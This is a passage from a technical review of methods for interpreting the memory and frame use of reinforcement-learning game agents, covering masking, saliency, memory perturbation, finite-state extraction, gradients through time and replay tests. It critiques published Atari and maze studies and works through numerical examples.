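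Hiding any one older frame made no obvious difference to the agent's play. Hiding the newest frame hurt it more, and hiding the two newest hurt it more still. When the three newest frames or all four were hidden, the agent's play nearly collapsed. When only the three older frames were hidden, it got worse but did not collapse. Shi and colleagues concluded that the earlier a frame is, the less it matters to the current decision.

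The results do not fully support this conclusion. Hiding frame 1, 2 or 3 alone made little difference, which distinguishes these frames from the newest one but does not show how they rank against each other. Redundancy between the frames may also have hidden the value of the older ones.

A simple example shows how this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose an agent needs the ball's position and velocity. It loses 1 point for each step its newest visible frame is behind the current one, and 2 points if fewer than two frames are visible, because it then can't calculate the velocity. If no frames are visible, it loses 6 points.

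| Hidden frames | Result in Shi and colleagues' experiment | Points lost by the simple agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | No obvious loss | 0 |
| 4 | More than for any older frame | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | Clear loss, no collapse | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Some loss, no collapse | 2 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Near collapse | 5 |
| All four | Near collapse | 6 |

The simple agent reproduces the reported order even though it can get the velocity equally well from any of the older frames when it can see frame 4. Each older frame is dispensable on its own, but together they are worth 2 points. Shapley values would give the frames 0.75, 1.08, 1.58 and 2.58 points from oldest to newest, so a frame's value appears to decline steadily with age. Among the older frames, this decline arises only because a more recent frame is a better substitute when frame 4 is missing, which never happens in ordinary play.

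Redundancy also affects the learned masks. If two frames show the same thing equally well, the reward for hiding pixels favours keeping one and hiding the other. The masks therefore show one set of pixels that is enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour, but other sets may work as well.

The agent's recurrent memory makes the experiment harder to interpret. The masks apply to positions in the stack, and every frame moves back one position at each step. An agent with position 3 masked saw that frame in full one step earlier, in position 4, and its memory may have kept what it needed. With position 4 masked, the agent sees the hidden details one step late, so part of the loss may come from slower reactions. A stricter test would keep a frame hidden from the moment it arrives until it leaves the stack.

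Black patches may also harm the agent's performance because it never saw them in training. Shi and colleagues argue that losing the background is not the cause, since the agent scored at least as well when the learned masks removed it. But those masks had been trained to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. The patches in the masking experiment had not, and their edges might activate filters that respond to real objects. Replacing a car with a plausible stretch of empty road, or with the same car in a different position, would reduce this problem.

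To explain the losses, Shi and colleagues trained a new mask network for each scheme. With part of frame 3 or 4 hidden, the new masks highlighted more of the earlier frames. The researchers describe this as the agent shifting its attention to recover the missing information. That may well be so, but the agent itself was unchanged, and only its input and the mask network differed. Each new network learned which of the remaining pixels were enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour under that scheme, even if the agent was playing badly. Training several mask networks for the same scheme would show how much the masks vary by chance, and applying the original network to the altered stacks would help to separate the effect of the new input from that of the new mask network.

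An average score is also a poor measure of how masking affects a single decision. A car may drift slightly to the left without losing points, or make one wrong turn that leads to a crash and a series of unfamiliar situations. In the comparison of training objectives, masks that all preserved the agent's score differed in how closely they preserved its actions. To explain one decision, a researcher would have to hide a frame in a recorded game, keep everything else the same, and compare the logits at that step with the originals.

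### Do recurrent agents still need stacked frames?

A recurrent agent receives each frame when it is new, so stacking that frame again for the next three steps seems redundant. Shi and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of agent. One was a feedforward agent, which has no recurrent memory and received stacked frames. The other four had the same recurrent design and received one, two, three or four frames at each step. The researchers averaged scores over five training runs.

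The recurrent agent with one frame did badly, and scores rose with each additional frame. The feedforward agent did about as well as a recurrent agent given the same stack of frames. Shi and colleagues concluded that recurrence alone is not enough for good performance in vision-based reinforcement learning, and that stacking frames is generally necessary. They suggest that a recurrent state loses information, and that occasional rewards give too weak a signal for the agent to learn what to remember.

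All four recurrent agents, including those with shorter stacks, received every frame of the game, so the differences must come from what they learned to store and retrieve. A better training method could therefore change the result.

Shi and colleagues also argued that the single-frame agent ignored earlier frames, because the current frame was brighter in their masks than the ones before it. This evidence is weak. The mask network has no memory and, for a single-frame agent, calculates each mask from one image, so an image gets the same mask whether it is current or three steps old. Differences in brightness between frames therefore depend only on what the frames show, and don't measure how much an old frame still influences the agent through the agent's memory.

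Other researchers have trained single-frame recurrent agents that play well. Hausknecht and Stone's deep recurrent Q-network roughly matched a four-frame agent on most of the games they tested. *Self-Attentive Associative Memory* (2020) reports perfect play in Pong for LSTM agents that saw one frame at a time, with the usual frame skip of four. *The Reactor* (2017) describes an Atari agent that used an LSTM instead of a frame stack, which saved computation because the image filters processed each frame only once.

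The closest comparison is *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)*, from the documentation of the CleanRL code library. It reports average scores over three training runs with PPO, which Shi and colleagues also used.

| Game | Four frames, no recurrence | One frame with LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.36 ± 0.20 | 19.78 ± 1.58 |
| Breakout | 414.66 ± 28.09 | 128.92 ± 31.10 |
| Beam Rider | 1915.93 ± 484.58 | 1536.20 ± 612.21 |

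In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, the single-frame agent did almost as well as the agent with a frame stack. In Breakout, it scored less than a third as much. The older OpenAI Baselines code gave nearly the same result for Breakout (407 with the stack, 139 with a single frame), so a bug in one program is unlikely to explain the gap. In Beam Rider, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

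These scores contradict the general claim that recurrent agents need stacks, but they support the practical advice for some games. CleanRL did not train a recurrent agent with four frames, so the table does not isolate the effect of the stack. CleanRL's standard preprocessing also combines two emulator frames into a single image, so a moving ball can appear twice, which hints at its line of travel. Testing a single-frame agent without memory would show how much of the Pong score depends on that hint.

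The claim that agents generally need stacked frames looks weaker outside Atari. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared one frame, four frames and an LSTM on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. In most games, agents with a stack did about as well as agents that saw only the current frame. The LSTM agents did best in Jumper but were unstable in Leaper and Ninja. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) found a clear benefit from recurrence in only one Procgen game, Chaser.

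That study gives its recurrent agents four stacked frames in Atari but single frames in Procgen and the 3D games of DMLab. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Predictive Processing Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) also combines an LSTM with four frames in Atari. Stacking four frames is the usual Atari setup, so its use here is not evidence that the agents would have failed without it.

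### Training differences that could explain the conflict

Recurrent agents are easy to train badly. PPO normally shuffles its training data, which doesn't harm a feedforward agent but destroys the order a recurrent agent's memory needs to learn from. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists five details an LSTM version needs: initialising the LSTM's weights suitably, starting its state at zero, resetting the state after each episode, keeping the training data in sequence, and rebuilding the states the agent had during play. A mistake in any of the last three could badly weaken an agent that receives one frame at a time, while an agent that receives a stack of frames could still see motion in its input.

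The length of the training sequences also affects how far back an agent learns to look. Hausknecht and Stone trained their agent on ten-step sequences and set its memory to zero at the start of each one. Ten steps are enough to learn to estimate a ball's velocity, but training this way makes it harder for the agent to learn to use older frames.

Training settings that work for an agent with stacked frames may not work for one with a memory. In a developer's informal runs, described in a discussion that Lightrun republished, LSTM agents learned Breakout more slowly than agents with stacks, and some did not learn it at all. Which ones failed depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. With PPO, the optimiser Adam worked and RMSProp did not, while with IMPALA, another training algorithm, the reverse was true. Weights & Biases' *PPO vs RecurrentPPO (aka PPO LSTM)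 on environments with masked velocity* found that stacking was faster than recurrence and usually as good or better, but its settings had been chosen for PPO without recurrence.

The memory design also varies. Shi and colleagues used a GRU, whereas the single-frame agents above used LSTMs. According to a log of single-frame runs on Weights & Biases, the LSTM had 128 units in OpenAI's code and 512 in a reimplementation. The reimplementation also gave the LSTM to the part of the network that chooses actions but not to the part that estimates value, which its developer lists as an error.

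Recurrent agents may also need more training. In Frostbite, Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent agent took about 12,000 episodes to find a reliable way past the first level, and its score then jumped. A shorter experiment would have missed this. After a fixed amount of training, an agent that learns slowly looks the same as one that cannot use its memory.

A fair test would require choosing the settings separately for each stack length, training every agent until its score stopped rising, including a single-frame agent without memory, and examining the memory directly.

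## How much does a recurrent agent's memory affect its next action?

At each step, a recurrent agent combines a new frame with its memory, the recurrent state from the previous step. Researchers can change either one and measure how much the action scores change. They can also examine the memory to find which of its units contribute to the chosen action or what sequence of states it passes through. Because these methods treat the memory as a whole, they can show that an action depended on it, but tracing the effect to a particular frame requires other methods.

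### Blurring the current frame

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders with A3C, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once. Each agent received one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels per step. Four layers of image filters processed the frame and passed the result to an LSTM with 256 units. The agents had no frame stack, so information about the ball's speed had to come through the LSTM.

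To find which parts of a frame mattered, the researchers blurred one small region at a time:

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ × (1 − M) + A × M

Here Iₜ is the frame at time t and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask that is strongest at pixel (i, j) and fades with distance, with a standard deviation of five pixels. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the result is blurred around (i, j) and sharp elsewhere. A blur mostly makes an object's position less certain, whereas a black or grey square would add edges that were not in the game.

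The saliency of a location is then

S(t, i, j) = ½ × ‖u(I₁, …, Iₜ₋₁, Iₜ) − u(I₁, …, Iₜ₋₁, Φ(Iₜ, i, j))‖²

where u is the list of logits and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. The researchers calculated S for every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 locations per frame, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen. They made a second map for the value estimate in the same way.

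The formula alters only frame t, so the memory that enters step t is the same in both terms. Low saliency in a region means that the agent did not need to see it sharply at that moment. The agent may still have relied heavily on what it saw there one step earlier, and no map of this kind can show that.

The formula also counts changes that don't affect the choice of action. If a blur raises all three logits of a three-action agent by 1, S is 1.5, although the action probabilities stay the same.

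The method passed a test with a known answer. Greydanus and his co-authors added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that showed the move a strong agent would make, and trained agents to copy that move. Control agents received random hints. The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but the method's maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that had learned to use them. The test does not cover information held in memory, because the hints were always in the current frame.

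### Did the Pong agent already know where the ball was going?

The Pong agent won more than 95 per cent of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return. As the ball approached the agent's paddle, the saliency map highlighted the paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the agent hit the shot, the map highlighted mainly the ball. By then neither paddle could change the outcome, so the agent was relying on an object that was no longer useful.

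Greydanus and colleagues attribute the low saliency of the approaching ball to the game's predictability. The ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent can learn a precise series of actions and has little need to look at the ball.

Another explanation is that the agent depends completely on the ball, but its memory already contains the ball's position and velocity from earlier frames. Blurring the ball in the latest frame would then change nothing, because the network could work out the same information from memory. Such a memory is plausible because Hausknecht and Stone found LSTM units that responded to the ball's bounces in flickering Pong, although their agent had to make up for the blank screens. A third possibility is that the blurred ball was still clear enough for the agent to use.

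The first two explanations predict different behavior when a ball arrives from an unfamiliar angle. An agent that tracks the ball in memory should move to meet it, while one that has learned a fixed series of actions should continue the series and miss. The published maps cannot be used to distinguish these cases, since both produce a dark area around the ball.

### Shrinking the memory by one per cent

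For the memory itself, Greydanus and colleagues used a different perturbation. An LSTM unit carries a cell value c from step to step and updates it as follows:

cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g

hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

The new content g comes from the current frame and the previous output hₜ₋₁. The gates f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, set how much old content the unit keeps, how much new content it adds, and how much it passes on. Blurring makes no sense for cell values because neighbouring units have no spatial relation, so the researchers reduced the whole cell state by 1 per cent, which slightly weakens the memory relative to the new frame, and measured how much the policy changed.

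In Pong and Breakout, the policy was most sensitive to this change just before the ball met the paddle. The pattern in Space Invaders was less clear. The researchers call the results preliminary and point out that the policy might be most sensitive to any perturbation just before contact. A simple control would be to shrink the signal from the image filters by 1 per cent at the same steps. If both curves rose equally before contact, the peak would not be specific to memory. Greydanus (2017) published the trained agents with the code, so others could run this control.

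A change of 1 per cent measures sensitivity, and that can differ greatly from reliance. To a first approximation, the logits move by

Δu ≈ −0.01 × Σⱼ cⱼ × ∂u/∂cⱼ

This is gradient times input, applied to the cell values and summed over all units, so it misses units that have saturated. Suppose two units keep all their old content, add nothing new, and pass everything on.

| Cell value | Output | Fall in output after shrinking by 1% | Fall after setting the cell to zero |
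|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.0039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.000056 | 0.999 |

The first unit appears about 70 times as important as the second in the shrinking test, but deleting the second would remove twice as much output. A unit at its limit could well store a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the agent has picked up a key. Opposite effects of different units can also cancel in the sum.

The test also changes only one part of the recurrent state, the cell values. It leaves unchanged the previous output hₜ₋₁, which an LSTM also passes on and uses to help set the gates and the new content.

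### Which memory units feed the chosen action?

In *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that tilts a circular maze to roll a marble through four rings to the centre. The robot sees the maze through an overhead camera and chooses one of four tilts or does nothing. They trained it in simulation, then fine-tuned it on the real maze. They wanted to understand the LSTM because it transferred to the real robot less easily than the image filters did.

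In this network, each action's score is a weighted sum of the LSTM outputs. The contribution of unit j to the chosen action a is therefore its weight times its activation, W(a, j) × h(j). Lee and colleagues set negative products to zero and divide each remaining product by their total. Either factor alone can mislead, as these four units show:

| Unit | Weight | Activation | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
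| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 68% |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | set to zero |

Unit 3 contributes most, although unit 1 has the largest weight and unit 2 the largest activation. On the real robot, fewer than 10 per cent of the units supplied half the score at each step. Some units contributed to only one action, and others contributed only when the marble was in a particular ring or a small part of one.

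"Half the score" here means half of the positive contributions, which add up to 1.18 in the example, although the actual score is 0.68. The measure also explains the chosen action's score, not its lead over the alternatives.

An LSTM unit's contribution does not necessarily come from earlier frames, because the output hₜ also includes information from the current frame. A unit whose gates discard the old content and admit the new can dominate the score without carrying anything from memory.

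Lee and colleagues looked for the influence of time by counting the steps between a unit's gate rising above a threshold and that unit's contribution becoming high. In 40 simulated runs, some of these delays exceeded 20 steps when the marble was near the centre, but they were 10 steps or fewer further out. Their explanation is that the marble accelerates faster near the centre, so the robot needs longer to slow it down before a turn.

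These offsets do not show how far back the decisive frame was. If an output gate opened 20 steps before the contribution rose, the cell may have received the decisive content at any point since then, or much earlier. The count also depends on both thresholds. To test whether the robot needed its memory, the researchers had to remove it.

### Withholding or resetting the memory

Lee and colleagues ran the network without passing on its previous cell values and outputs, so each decision used only the current image. The robot could still move the marble towards the inner rings, but it took longer to get the marble through the opening one ring from the centre than through those in the outer rings. They concluded that the LSTM used memory to improve its actions in the inner part of the maze, which fits the longer offsets there.

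This is more direct evidence than the offsets, but the researchers give no times for the normal network in each ring, so the inner opening could be harder to pass even with memory. An empty memory is also an unusual input mid-run and, like black frames in a stack, may make the network behave as if the run had just begun.

Research on training gives some idea of how much an empty memory disturbs a network. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, introduced R2D2, an Atari agent that trains its LSTM on stored stretches of play. The LSTM's memory at the start of each stretch can be set to zeros or to the state saved during the original play. In a summary of the paper, Vitalab (2020) reports that starting from zeros distorted the network's outputs considerably more than starting from the saved state. The distortion was smaller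 by the end of a stretch because the network had time to recover.

A researcher could use this recovery to measure how far back a decision depends on memory, by emptying the memory n steps before the decision, running the network forward on the original frames, and comparing the final logits with the originals. If they match for n = 10, the agent can make that decision without anything older than the last ten frames. If they differ, either something older mattered or the network has not yet recovered from having its memory emptied.

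If a memory unit keeps 80 per cent of its content at each step, emptying it leaves a shortfall of 0.8ⁿ times its old value after n steps. The shortfall is 33 per cent after 5 steps, 11 per cent after 10, and about 1 per cent after 20. A unit that stores a fact until the end of the episode would not recover unless the fact came into view again. Repeating the test with a memory from another episode, instead of zeros, would show how much of the difference is due to the empty state itself.

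### Reading the memory of a Doom agent

In some games the researcher does not know in advance what the agent's memory might contain. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents an interactive tool for exploring it. The agent plays a navigation task in ViZDoom, a research version of the 3D game Doom, where it must collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order. It dies if it takes one out of turn. It sees only a 90-degree view, so it would benefit from remembering what it has collected and where things are.

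The agent's memory is a GRU with 128 units, each with a value between −1 and 1. DRLViz draws an episode as a heat map with one row per unit and one column per time step, up to 525 columns. Timelines below the heat map show events in the game, such as when an item comes into view. The user can select an interval and sort the rows by total activation, by how much they change, or by how far their average inside the interval differs from their average outside it. Another view places time steps with similar memories close together.

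Three specialists each explored the agent for 35 minutes. One, who had designed the agent and the task, found two units that changed shortly before the agent picked up the health pack and then kept their values until the end of the episode. He interpreted them as flags that made the agent look for the sphere next. He also saw the agent turn right for about 15 steps to escape a dead end it had already visited, and concluded that it had not stored the dead end in memory.

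Such readings can easily be wrong, as another specialist found. He saw a unit switch from negative to positive when the green armour came into view, and concluded that it recorded whether the agent had seen that item. But in another episode, which began with no armour in view, the unit stayed near zero at the start. The first episode had begun with the red armour in view. He then decided that the unit recorded whether the agent had seen any armour, and also whether it had collected the green armour.

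Jaunet and colleagues offer these findings as hypotheses to be tested later. A unit's activation can track an event in the game without affecting the action. Their tool presents the units with the highest total activation as most involved in decisions, but the marble-maze example shows that a very active unit with a small weight may contribute little.

Programs that decode memory automatically have the same limitation. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a linear decoder recovered an agent's position from its recurrent state as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), a similar decoder recovered the row and column of a hidden key from an agent's memory. The paper notes that this shows only that the information is present, and it tests whether the policy uses that information with separate interventions.

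Jaunet and colleagues made one intervention, on an agent that had to collect health packs and avoid poison. They kept the half of its 512 memory units with the highest activation and set the rest to zero. The table gives averages over 100 episodes.

| Memory | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 units | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Most active 256 units | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

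The agent played almost as well with half its memory, and the researchers suggest that at least 256 units were not essential. They did not report a run with the least active half or a random half, so the result does not show that high activation identifies the important units. If the memory stores each fact several times, any half might work. The result also does not show how much the agent needs information from earlier frames, because the current frame affects the action through the same units.

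### Turning a recurrent agent into a finite-state machine

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) replace the agent's continuous memory with a finite set of states. This produces a Moore machine, in which each state is labelled with an action and each observation moves the machine from its current state to the next. If there are few enough states, a person can see whether the next action depends on the current state, the observation or both.

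The conversion begins with a trained agent and recordings of its play. The researchers train two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. One compresses the agent's recurrent state and the other compresses the output of its image filters, both into codes in which every number must be −1, 0 or 1. They then insert both autoencoders into the agent, so that its memory and its images pass through these codes. If the score falls, they train the new network to match the original agent's action probabilities.

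They then record every memory code, image code and transition that occurs while the network plays. The resulting machine may have thousands of states. A standard algorithm merges interchangeable states, and the researchers also merge observations that have identical effects.

The first test used a task with a known answer. A hidden mode changes over time, and the agent must choose the action that matches the current mode. In the Amnesia version, each observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the observations give no information about the mode, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only when it begins, so the agent has to both observe the mode and remember it.

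Across four combinations of code sizes for each version, 11 of the 12 machines matched the smallest correct one. The exception was a Tracker machine with 50 states instead of 10, which chose correctly 98 per cent of the time. The machine for Blind had a single observation symbol, and in the machine for Amnesia a given observation always led to the same state, regardless of the previous state.

The table gives the results for six Atari games with one pair of code sizes. All the agents had a 32-unit GRU and played deterministic versions of the games.

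| Game | Agent's score | Machine's score | States, before and after merging | Observations, before and after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 → 3 | 372 → 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 → 33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 2621 → 14 | 2605 → 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 1888 → 8 | 1871 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1820 | 1235 | 1625 → 12 | 1620 → 29 |

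Koul and colleagues conclude that the Pong agent needs no memory, because each observation leads to the same action regardless of the memory state. The Freeway and Bowling agents ignore the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up, and the Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop. The other three machines use both memory and observations, but those for Breakout and Space Invaders are imperfect copies of their agents. The Breakout machine, for example, failed to press the fire button after clearing the first set of bricks.

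The evidence is strongest for Bowling and Freeway. Even before merging, every image in these games had the same code, so the rest of the network received the same image signal at every step. The agent still matched the original score without further training, so it effectively played as well without the images.

### Why the Pong agent seems to need neither memory nor images

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion about Pong in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They argue that merging combines states from unrelated moments of the game, so they work with the unmerged machine. They replace each stretch without branches with a single arrow, leaving only the decision points, the states where the next state depends on what the agent sees.

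One Pong machine had a decision point that the agent reached once per round, with three loops leading out of it. To find what separated two branches, the researchers used integrated gradients, with an image from one branch as the baseline for an image from the other. The two images were almost identical, but the ball starts from a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate loop for each. The scores highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which on its own looks like sensible play.

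To test whether each branch mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and forced the machine down the most common branch instead. They left a branch out if the score didn't drop without it. In Pong, a single fixed loop won just as well. They compare the original agent to a driver who picks between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number, so that the choice depends on the temperature even though knowing it doesn't help the driver.

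The same procedure removed every decision point in all seven Atari games they tried.

| Game | States | Decision points | Decision points after removing branches | Decision points after merging states instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Boxing | 1097 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Breakout | 1659 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Ms. Pacman | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 2244 | 18 | 0 | 17 |
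| Space Invaders | 1914 | 35 | 0 | 11 |

Scores did not fall in any game. The result was the same for agents trained with R2D2, which scored far higher in several of the games. So Koul and colleagues found that a Pong agent did not need memory, while Danesh and colleagues found one that did not need images. The agents' separate training runs are probably not the main reason for this difference.

In a game without randomness, memory and images can carry the same information. Suppose an agent repeats the actions up, up, down, down, and sees images 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. A machine with four states can reproduce this by counting and ignoring the images. A machine with only two states, "up" and "down", can also reproduce it if images 1 and 4 lead to "up" and images 2 and 3 lead to "down". Both machines play identically, so the recordings don't favour either one. Merging states favours the second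 machine because it has fewer states.

This would also explain how a Pong agent can manage without memory even though a single frame does not show the ball's direction. If the agent plays the same rally every time, the ball always travels the same way at a given spot. Playing Pong in general still requires knowing the ball's velocity, but this agent may never encounter two frames that look alike and call for different moves.

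In Boxing, the machine had no decision points before merging and 14 afterward. Each original state had been followed by only one observation, but after the algorithm combined many of these states, the next state depended on the image. Merging may partly explain Koul and colleagues' finding that their Boxing agent used both memory and images.

Removing branches is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a game without randomness, repeating the actions from a good run earns the same score, so a successful policy that ignores the screen always exists. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that an agent need not have learned such a policy. Their agents did respond to images at most of the decision points, and the experiment shows that these responses were not useful in the games as played. It does not show what the network would do with an image that never occurred at that point in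 the recordings, because the machine has no transition for it.

Their results for tasks with randomness are different. The machines for balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm each kept two decision points, which responded understandably to speeds and angles. The machine for landing a spacecraft kept 184 of its 195 decision points. When the researchers added randomness to Atari, different episodes produced mostly different states, and they could not obtain a readable machine. They suggest that their compression may be inadequate, or that the agents store many fixed routines and pick the one that best fits what they see.

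Separating the effect of memory from that of images requires situations in which the two conflict. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable task, although its observations are short lists of numbers, not images. In the Endless T-Maze, the agent receives a cue for left or right at the start of each corridor and must turn accordingly at the far end, where a new corridor begins with a new cue. One could record two runs with opposite cues and swap their recurrent states just before the junction. An agent that relies on its memory of the cue should then turn the wrong way in both.

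## How can influence be traced through memory to one earlier frame?

A frame from 30 steps ago is no longer part of a recurrent agent's input, so its direct influence must have come through 30 updates of the recurrent state. Researchers can trace that influence backwards with derivatives, a method called backpropagation through time. They can also do a replay test, in which they change the old frame in a recording and run the network forward again. Derivatives take much less computation, but they can be close to zero even for a frame that determines the action.

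### Backpropagation through time

Write hₜ for the recurrent state after step t, xₜ for the frame at that step, and F, as before, for the output being explained. A small change to the frame k steps earlier changes the memory at that step, which changes the memory at the next step, and so on up to the decision. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product:

∂F/∂xₜ₋ₖ = ∂F/∂hₜ × Dₜ × Dₜ₋₁ × … × Dₜ₋ₖ₊₁ × ∂hₜ₋ₖ/∂xₜ₋ₖ

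Each D is the derivative of one step's memory with respect to the memory one step before, and a lag of k steps requires multiplying k of them. Training software already computes these products, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every earlier frame. But training code often stops the pass after a fixed number of steps to save computation. Unless the researcher removes that limit, frames from before the cutoff get a gradient of exactly zero, even if they influenced the decision.

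The simplest case is a memory with one number, which keeps 90 per cent of its value at each step and adds the new input:

hₜ = 0.9 × hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Every D is 0.9, so the memory's sensitivity to an input k steps back is 0.9ᵏ. The table compares this with other factors.

| Factor per step | Lag 1 | Lag 10 | Lag 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

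A small difference in the factor makes a large difference at long lags. In a real network each D is a matrix, so some combinations of memory units can fade quickly while others persist.

Gradients that grow are also hard to interpret. An LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1, so it can never change by more than 2. A gradient of 117 means a tiny change to the old frame is magnified, but replacing the frame has a far smaller effect than the gradient implies.

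### Has the agent forgotten, or has the gradient failed?

With a decay factor of 0.9, the tiny gradient at lag 50 correctly reflects how little that frame still affects the memory. Raising the input from 50 steps earlier by 1 changes the memory by only 0.005. Old frames can still matter together, because if all inputs are equally strong, those at least 10 steps old supply 35 per cent of the memory's content, although none supplies more than 3.5 per cent.

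A gradient can also be tiny when the agent has forgotten nothing. Suppose a cue at the start of a corridor is x = 1 for "turn right" and x = −1 for "turn left". The agent stores it as

h = tanh(5x)

and keeps h unchanged until the junction, where the logit of "right" minus the logit of "left" is 3h. With x = 1, h is 0.9999 and the agent turns right with a probability of 95 per cent. The gradient of h with respect to x is 5 × (1 − h²), or about 0.0009, because tanh is almost flat there. But with x = −1, h becomes −0.9999 and the probability of turning right falls to 5 per cent. The cue decides the action, and the gradient barely registers it.

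The failure can get worse with time. Suppose a memory unit follows hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) and receives a cue of 1 or −1, followed by zeros. It settles at 0.96 or −0.96 and stays there. The memory is reliable because small disturbances die out near those values, but for the same reason each D there is only about 0.17, so the gradient with respect to the cue shrinks toward zero as the steps accumulate.

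| Memory | Gradient | Change in memory when the cue goes from 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fading by 10% per step, lag 10 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Fading by 10% per step, lag 50 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Stored cue, any lag | 0.0009 | 2.00 |
| Self-correcting unit, lag 10 | 0.00000002 | 1.91 |

Integrated gradients detect the stored cue because the path from the baseline to the real input passes through the steep part of tanh. They attribute tanh(5) − tanh(0) = 0.9999 points to the cue with a baseline of x = 0, and twice as many with a baseline of x = −1.

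The self-correcting unit is harder to score because nearly all of the change in its output happens while the cue is below 0.01. With a baseline of zero, the correct score at lag 10 is 0.96, but an approximation with 50 evenly spaced steps, each evaluated at its midpoint, misses most of the change and gives about 0.006. A researcher can catch the error by checking whether the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual cue and the baseline. In memories like this, it's safer to replace the cue and run the network.

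### The replay test

A replay test needs a recorded episode and a copy of the agent. It works as follows:

1. Record every frame and action, the recurrent state before each step, and any other inputs, such as the previous reward.
2. Run the network over the unaltered recording and check that it reproduces the original outputs.
3. Choose a decision, an output F and an earlier frame at lag k.
4. Load the recurrent state from just before that frame and feed the network a replacement frame.
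5. Feed it the original frames that followed, up to the decision, and let it update its memory at each step.
6. Compare F and the preferred action with the originals.
7. Repeat with other replacements and other lags.

The replacement frame determines what the test can detect. Replacing the stored cue with a copy at half brightness (x = 0.5) leaves the probability of turning right at 95 per cent, while a blank frame lowers it to 50 per cent and the opposite cue lowers it to 5 per cent. The best replacement is often a real frame from another episode that differs only in the detail under study. If the cue stays on the screen for 20 frames, replacing one of them may change nothing, so the test should also replace all 20 together.

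Testing a frame at lag k takes k + 1 steps of the network. Testing every lag from 0 to 50 for one decision therefore takes 1,326 steps, whereas the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass over 51 steps. A single altered run can continue to the end of the episode and show the frame's effect on every later decision, without a separate run for each. In an episode of 525 steps, replacing each frame once would take 138,075 steps and cover every pair of frame and decision. If the network has no frame stack, its image filters need to process only the replacement frames, because their output for the other frames stays the same. Testing 256 regions of each frame separately would take 256 times as many steps.

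### Keeping the recording fixed or letting the game run on

The procedure above keeps the later frames and actions fixed, so it measures direct influence through memory. However, the recorded frames may no longer match what the agent would have done. If the altered memory would have made the agent turn left five steps before the decision, the remaining frames show a route it would not have taken. It helps to note the first step at which the agent's preferred action changes.

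Alternatively, the game can continue from the altered frame, with the agent choosing its own actions and the game producing new frames. This requires saved states of the game and the network, and the same random numbers in both runs. It measures total influence, which includes the effect of earlier actions on what the agent sees later.

The two versions can give opposite answers. Suppose an agent sees an arrow pointing up, moves to the upper side of a corridor, and later picks whichever door is closer to its position. Replacing the arrow with one pointing down doesn't change the choice of door if the later frames stay as recorded, because the current frame still shows the agent on the upper side. If the game continues from the changed frame instead, the agent moves to the lower side and picks the other door. The arrow affects the choice through the agent's position, even though the agent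 doesn't need to remember the arrow.

Once the runs diverge, it may be impossible to compare the same decision in both, because the agent may reach the doors at a different time or not at all. It then makes more sense to compare the routes or final scores than the logits at a fixed step. For attribution to memory, the fixed recording is the better choice.

### Vanishing saliency in trained networks

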